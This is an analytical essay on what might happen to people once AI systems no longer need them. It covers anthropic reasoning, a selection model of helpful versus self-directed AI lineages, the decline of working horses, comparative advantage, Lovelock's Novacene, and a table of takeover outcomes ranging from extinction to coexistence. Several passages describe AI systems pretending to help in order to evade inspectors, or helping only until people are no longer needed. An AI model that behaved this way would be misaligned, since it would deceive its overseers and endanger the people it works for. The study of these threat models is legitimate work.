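Someone who began by thinking the two futures equally likely should now give the large one about a 0.1 per cent chance. The argument assigns a lower probability to a larger machine civilization. Preposterous Universe's *Nick Bostrom on Anthropic Selection and Living in a Simulation*, a podcast by the physicist Sean Carroll, raises the worry that this settles the future of civilization by reasoning alone.

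Bousso admits that people who reasoned this way ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion. But if everyone who ever lives bets on not being among the first 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of them will win.

The standard reply is that the answer depends on the *reference class*, the group among which someone is supposed to be typical. If the class is human beings, the argument counts against there being vastly more humans, but it has no bearing on the number of machines. People could be typical humans and still lose their position to a trillion machines next century. If the class is all intelligent observers, machines that are observers count, and a vast successor population does look unlikely. If the class is conscious beings, only conscious machines count. The argument then gives someone who doubts that machines can be conscious no reason to doubt that they will be numerous.

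Bousso argues that the class should rest on general criteria that people meet, and that nobody should design it afterwards to make people look special. This rule excludes a class such as "observers born before thinking machines", which would make everyone alive today typical whatever happened next. It leaves open whether to use humans, conscious beings or intelligent objects, all of which people recognized as groups long before the question arose. These classes give different answers, so the argument provides little evidence about machines unless there is an independent reason to prefer one of them.

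Another objection from some philosophers is that a person is more likely to exist at all in a world with more observers. That assumption multiplies the odds of the large future by 1,000, which exactly cancels the factor of 1/1000. Bostrom and others reply that the same assumption would let someone infer an enormous population merely from being alive.

Even if Bousso is right, his argument applies only to successors that are very numerous or long-lived, and machines could control people without being either. They could rule for a century and then break down, or a single system could control the world's electricity and food. That system would add only one observer, so people would still be typical observers while it governed them.

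## What happens to people once machines do not need them

A system that controlled the world's electricity and food might still treat people well. Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would need people to feed, mend and multiply them. Lo and Zhao tested that reasoning with a mathematical model in November 2026 and found that needing people is not enough to make machines kind, because machines that help people must also get more in return than machines that don't.

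### Help as insurance

In the model, lineages of AI systems compete to make copies. Lo and Zhao call an instance *aligned*, in a narrow sense, if it spends part of its resources on a service to people, and *self-directed* if it spends everything on copying. Suppose one lineage keeps people healthy, and healthy people build more data centers. If every lineage can use those data centers, the helpful one spends resources on a benefit its rivals get without contributing, so it gradually loses ground to them. All the lineages need people in this case, but looking after people gives none of them an advantage over its rivals.

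Helping people can benefit machines if the machines sometimes break down together. The copies in a lineage may share weights, software and data centers, so one failure can stop them all, and for now they rely mostly on people to restore them. If people restore the helpful instances first, helping slightly disadvantages a lineage in normal times but saves it in a disaster. The machines don't have to understand this for it to happen, because lineages that don't help shrink more in each failure.

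The following illustration uses invented numbers, not Lo and Zhao's. A share f of a lineage helps people. In normal years, which make up 80 per cent of the total, helpers multiply by 1.5 and the others by 2, because helping uses up resources. In failure years, the other 20 per cent, only a tenth of the others survive, but half of the helpers do, because people repair them. The lineage's long-run growth rate is then:

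0.8 × ln(2 − 0.5f) + 0.2 × ln(0.1 + 0.4f)

| Share that helps | Normal year | Failure year | Five years with one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 2 | × 0.1 | × 1.6 |
| 0.6 | × 1.7 | × 0.34 | × 2.8 |
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 0.5 | × 2.5 |

A lineage without helpers grows fastest in four years out of five, but a single failure undoes more than three doublings. Long-run growth is highest when three-fifths of the instances help (f = 0.6), so lineages with that proportion will eventually outnumber the rest.

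### Accuracy and self-repair

The result depends on people repairing the right machines. The survival figures in the example would arise if each repair saved 60 copies in 100, and people repaired five-sixths of the helpers and, by mistake, one-sixth of the others. If people repaired every helper and none of the others, the best share would rise to 0.8. If they repaired only two-thirds of the helpers and a third of the others, it would fall to zero, even though helpers would still be twice as likely to be repaired.

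It also depends on machines being bad at repairing themselves. If they can restore a further fraction r of every type without people, the best share is 0.6 − 2r, which reaches zero at r = 0.3. The machines' own efforts then save only half as many copies as a human repair does, so helping stops being worthwhile well before people become useless. Lo and Zhao give a harsher case, in which failures occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses a tenth of an instance's resources. In that case, helpfulness does not last once machines can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, however accurately people choose.

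Machines could cross this threshold without better technology. Suppose in the example that r is 0.1 and that people's total capacity for repairs is fixed. The best share starts at 0.4 and falls to zero by the time the machine population has tripled, because each machine can then expect only a third as much human help. Machines might also put resources into their own repair equipment. In the model, once this protects them better than helping people does, they stop helping all at once.

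People might also stop checking which systems deserve their help. Checking takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefit, each person does better by leaving the work to others. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as a trait that dies out because careful people have fewer descendants. This is hard to believe of human society, where a regulator can do the checking and taxes can pay for it. A more plausible danger, which Lo and Zhao model separately, is that people lose the ability to manage without AI. The more rarely AI fails, the less reason people have to keep up their old skills.

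### When some help is not enough

People may die out even if a lineage helps them as much as suits its own growth. If a helper does people as much good as a self-directed instance does harm, then once machines vastly outnumber people, at least half of all instances must help for people to survive. With r at 0.1, the share of helpers that best suits the lineage's growth in the example is only 0.4. The machines would also grow by about 10 per cent a year without any human repairs, so they would come to vastly outnumber people, who would eventually die out.

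The outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting position, varying only when failures occurred. In each, people's capacity for repairs grew with their numbers. In 52 per cent of the simulations, machines became helpful enough within ten human generations for the human population to keep growing. Early failures helped people by holding back the machines while the human population grew.

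If machines cannot repair themselves at all, people in the model never die out, even when machines help them too little. In one simulation, only 20 per cent of machine instances helped people, although people needed help from 32 per cent. The human population declined until it could no longer make enough repairs, and the machines collapsed. People then recovered, and the number of machines began to grow again. The machines' dependence on people therefore prevents human extinction in the model without making the machines kind, but it would do little for the people alive during a decline.

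### After control ends

People can now refuse to copy systems that behave badly, which is more direct than selective repair. Lo and Zhao show that harsher penalties do not always work better. In their example, honest helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 per cent, and inspectors misjudge one system in ten. A penalty below about 12 per cent is too weak to make helping worthwhile. Above about 56 per cent, pretending does better than honest helping, because inspectors sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise successful pretenders.

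Good behavior established by control can also erode once control ends. If people then stop distinguishing helpful systems from the rest, and helping lowers the ratio of fully helpful systems to self-directed ones by 5 per cent per generation of AI, that ratio falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after fifty generations (0.95⁵⁰), which might take 25 years. Erosion is much slower if people keep favoring helpful systems to some extent. In three simulations of this kind, instances still helped at least 87 per cent of the time, on average, during the first human generation, but the long-run shares were between 20 and 48 per cent. People could easily mistake the early figures for proof that the machines would stay helpful.

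### What the model leaves out

The model's main limit is that it assumes selection and leaves out deliberate design. Companies choose what to train, and a machine able to plan might help people for reasons of its own, or pretend to help until it no longer needed them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this. They also assume that instances of a lineage act independently, although copies of one model often behave alike. If all the instances acted together, the mixture in the example would be impossible, and the lineage would do best to help while r was below about 0.085 and stop helping above it.

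Nobody knows the real values of the quantities in the model, so Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations from guessed ranges. Machines helped enough for human survival in 2.4 per cent of them, even though the machines could not repair themselves. That figure is not a forecast, but it rose to 36 per cent when people also rewarded good behavior in normal times with a bonus worth a fifth of what an instance earns. If such rewards cover the full cost of helping, machines that always help do best in the model. Paying for good service every day therefore looks more promising than waiting for disasters, as long as the machines still want what people can pay.

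### Horses after the engine

Working horses are the best-documented case of a population that lost its usefulness. The United States had 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and 3.1 million in 1960 (Kilby, 2007, *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*). Tractors did more work for less money. In one study from the American South, tractors cut the operating cost per acre of some tasks by up to half (cited in Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*).

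Most of the early decline probably came from owners not breeding replacements. The number of animals slaughtered at inspected plants for pet food and similar uses equalled only 6 per cent of the year's fall in population in 1940, but almost half by 1956.

Machines at first increased the demand for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but passengers and freight then needed horses to get to and from the stations. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, puts the peak of England's working horses at 3.25 million in 1901, with fewer than two million left by 1924. The earlier rise in demand did not show what would happen once engines could do the remaining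 work.

The number of horses in America later recovered because people enjoyed riding them. Kilby cites an industry survey that found 9.2 million in 2003, though other counts were much lower. EquiManagement's *Business Briefs* gives 6.7 million from the industry's 2023 survey. A population can therefore survive after it stops being useful if those in charge like having it around, but they decide how large it will be.

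Wild horses also have legal protection, but people set its terms and changed them when it became expensive. Until the 1960s Americans could freely capture them or kill them for pet food, and a 1971 law banned this on federal land. The agency in charge now sets an upper limit for each herd, removes the surplus and gives some horses birth control. In 2006 about 32,000 wild horses and burros lived on the range and another 26,000 in holding facilities. Keeping the captured animals took half the programme's budget. From December 2004 the law let the agency sell those that nobody would adopt, with no restriction on what buyers did with them.

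People have advantages that horses lacked when engines replaced them. People own property, vote, organize and decide how many children to have. They can also foresee being replaced. But most of these advantages depend on institutions that machines might be running by then.

### Why people do not trade with ants

A common argument that powerful machines would not trade with humans is that humans do not trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that this gets the reason wrong, because ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, searching walls for leaks and chasing off other insects. A colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, or roughly three dollars' worth of sugar. Grace estimates that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for five dollars, while a human cleaner costs about 35 dollars an hour.

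People don't make this deal with ants because they can't explain it to them. Even a simple agreement, such as the ants leaving the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would save both sides trouble. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle would not apply. But Grace grants that people might eventually have less to offer machines than ants could offer people, because ants fit into places that people can't, whereas machines may be able to do everything people do.

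The comparison with ants removes one reason for pessimism, but communication also makes coercion possible. A slave-owner can tell a slave what to do and what will happen if he refuses, which nobody can do with an ant. People's ability to understand an offer from machines therefore does not ensure that the offer will be fair.

### What comparative advantage promises

Economists have a more general argument that people would still have something to sell, even if machines were better at everything. It is the principle of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or cook 100 meals, and a person can write one report or cook five meals. The machine gives up one report for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. If the person cooks five meals and trades them to the machine's owner for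 three reports, the person ends up with three reports instead of one, and the owner gives up three reports instead of the five the machine could have written in the time it needs to cook those meals.

The gain is real, but it may be too small to live on. In this example the owner will never give more than five reports for an hour of the person's work, because the machine can write five reports in three minutes. If machine time costs two dollars an hour, the person can earn at most ten cents an hour. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* points out that the principle does not determine how the two sides divide the gains. Clark notes that there was always some wage at which all of England's horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed.

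Human wages could stay high if machine time were scarce. Econlib gives the example of a radiologist who keeps some tasks because the computers are more valuable reading thousands of other scans. If machine time cost 1,000 dollars an hour, the radiologist could earn up to 50 dollars an hour. This argument is good while chips are scarce, but it gets weaker if factories can double the supply of machines every year or two. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* notes that new kinds of work have so far appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, replies that earlier machines each replaced particular tasks, whereas AI might do all of them, including the new ones.

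Machines would also make many goods cheaper, so a low wage might buy more than it does now. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* accepts that this weakens the comparison with horses, because AI could cut living costs more broadly than tractors did. But food needs land and energy, which machines could use as well. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if machines could replace people completely at lower cost, the resources that keep a worker alive would be better used for more AI labor. If so, rising prices for land and energy could leave people unable to afford food even while manufactured goods became almost free.

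Even a living wage would not make people safe. A contributor to *Comparative Advantage and AI* points out that the theorem of comparative advantage assumes each side can choose to be left alone. It shows that trading is better than having no contact, but it does not rule out that one side could gain more by taking what the other has. The theorem is most useful to people who already have secure property and some income besides wages, and people might have lost both by then.

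### Lovelock's argument

James Lovelock was a British scientist best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps keep the Earth fit for life. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would soon design and build themselves and become far more intelligent than people. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from the book published in Nautilus, he argued that there would be no war because the cyborgs would "initially at least" need the whole organic world to keep the planet cool.

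The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and Lovelock believed that life had kept the Earth from overheating by removing carbon dioxide from the air and evaporating water. The NZ Herald gives his example of a conifer that stays cooler than a nearby slate roof on a hot day. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) reports Lovelock's view that neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate temperatures much above 50 °C.

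Life affects the climate, but scientists have long disagreed about whether life also regulates it. Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes a computer model that persuaded some doubters. On the model's imaginary planet, white daisies spread when the planet gets hot and, without intending to, cool it back down by reflecting sunlight.

Even if Gaia works as Lovelock thought, his conclusion does not follow. Machines might cool the Earth in other ways, and Lovelock himself suggested that they could cover large areas with mirrors. Processors often run hotter than 50 °C if something carries the heat away. The Sun brightens by only about one per cent every hundred million years, and in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future*, Lovelock said that beings who thought 10,000 times faster than people might not worry about such a distant problem. A machine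 economy that kept doubling would heat the planet much sooner, but it could respond by using less energy or moving into space.

Another problem with the argument is that machines wanting a cool Earth might keep the forests and plankton that cool it, but not people, who are currently warming it. Lovelock did not expect the partnership to last anyway. According to Powell, he thought machines might replace plants with electronic equivalents, causing oxygen levels to plummet, and that "organic Gaia will probably die". Until then, he imagined, cyborg scientists might exhibit people much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants.

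### From neglect to coexistence

Machines that did not need people could treat them in very different ways.

| Outcome | What could lead to it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction through neglect | Machines take the land and energy that people live on | Animals that lost their habitat |
| Deliberate killing | People threaten the machines or stand in their way | Human campaigns against wolves |
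| A small protected population | Machines value people but limit their numbers | Wild horses |
| Comfortable dependence | Machines support people who do no useful work | Riding horses |
| Separation | Machines do most of their work away from Earth | Species in separate niches |
| Coexistence with some human say | Machines keep gaining by treating people well | No close one |

People could go extinct through neglect, without any hostility from machines. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a future in which robots become the main producers and consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels then earns more than growing food, pollution that doesn't harm machines builds up, and most people starve within a few years. Their timetable, with humanoid robots commonplace from 2027, looks far too early. The same process could happen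 later, but only if nobody with power over land cares enough to keep farming going.

How much machines would have to care about people to spare them depends on how much they would give up by doing so. While they were confined to the Earth's land, leaving all cropland alone would mean giving up about an eighth of it. Once they could use most of the Sun's output, they would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth, as MIRI grants. A slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore be too weak during the early expansion, when people would be most at risk, but strong enough later. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay machines by about a month rather than a year, and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions closer to 50 per cent than 99.

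Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives two reasons why machines that had seized power might spare people. They might care about people a little, or expect some other powerful party to reward them for it. But killing many people might make the takeover easier, and some machines might want to harm people. Training on human writing could plausibly lead machines to care about people or to want to harm them, since that writing contains much affection for people and many stories about destroying them.

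People could survive under either protection or comfortable dependence, but their lives could be very different under each. Someone with good food, medicine and company might live better than most people do now. But neither arrangement would give people a way to object if the machines changed the terms. For people to coexist with machines and have a real say, the machines would need a reason to keep treating them well even after the machines could manage alone. That reason could come from the machines' own goals or from rewards that people could still offer or withhold. People can influence those goals and rewards most easily while they still decide which systems to build, copy and repair.
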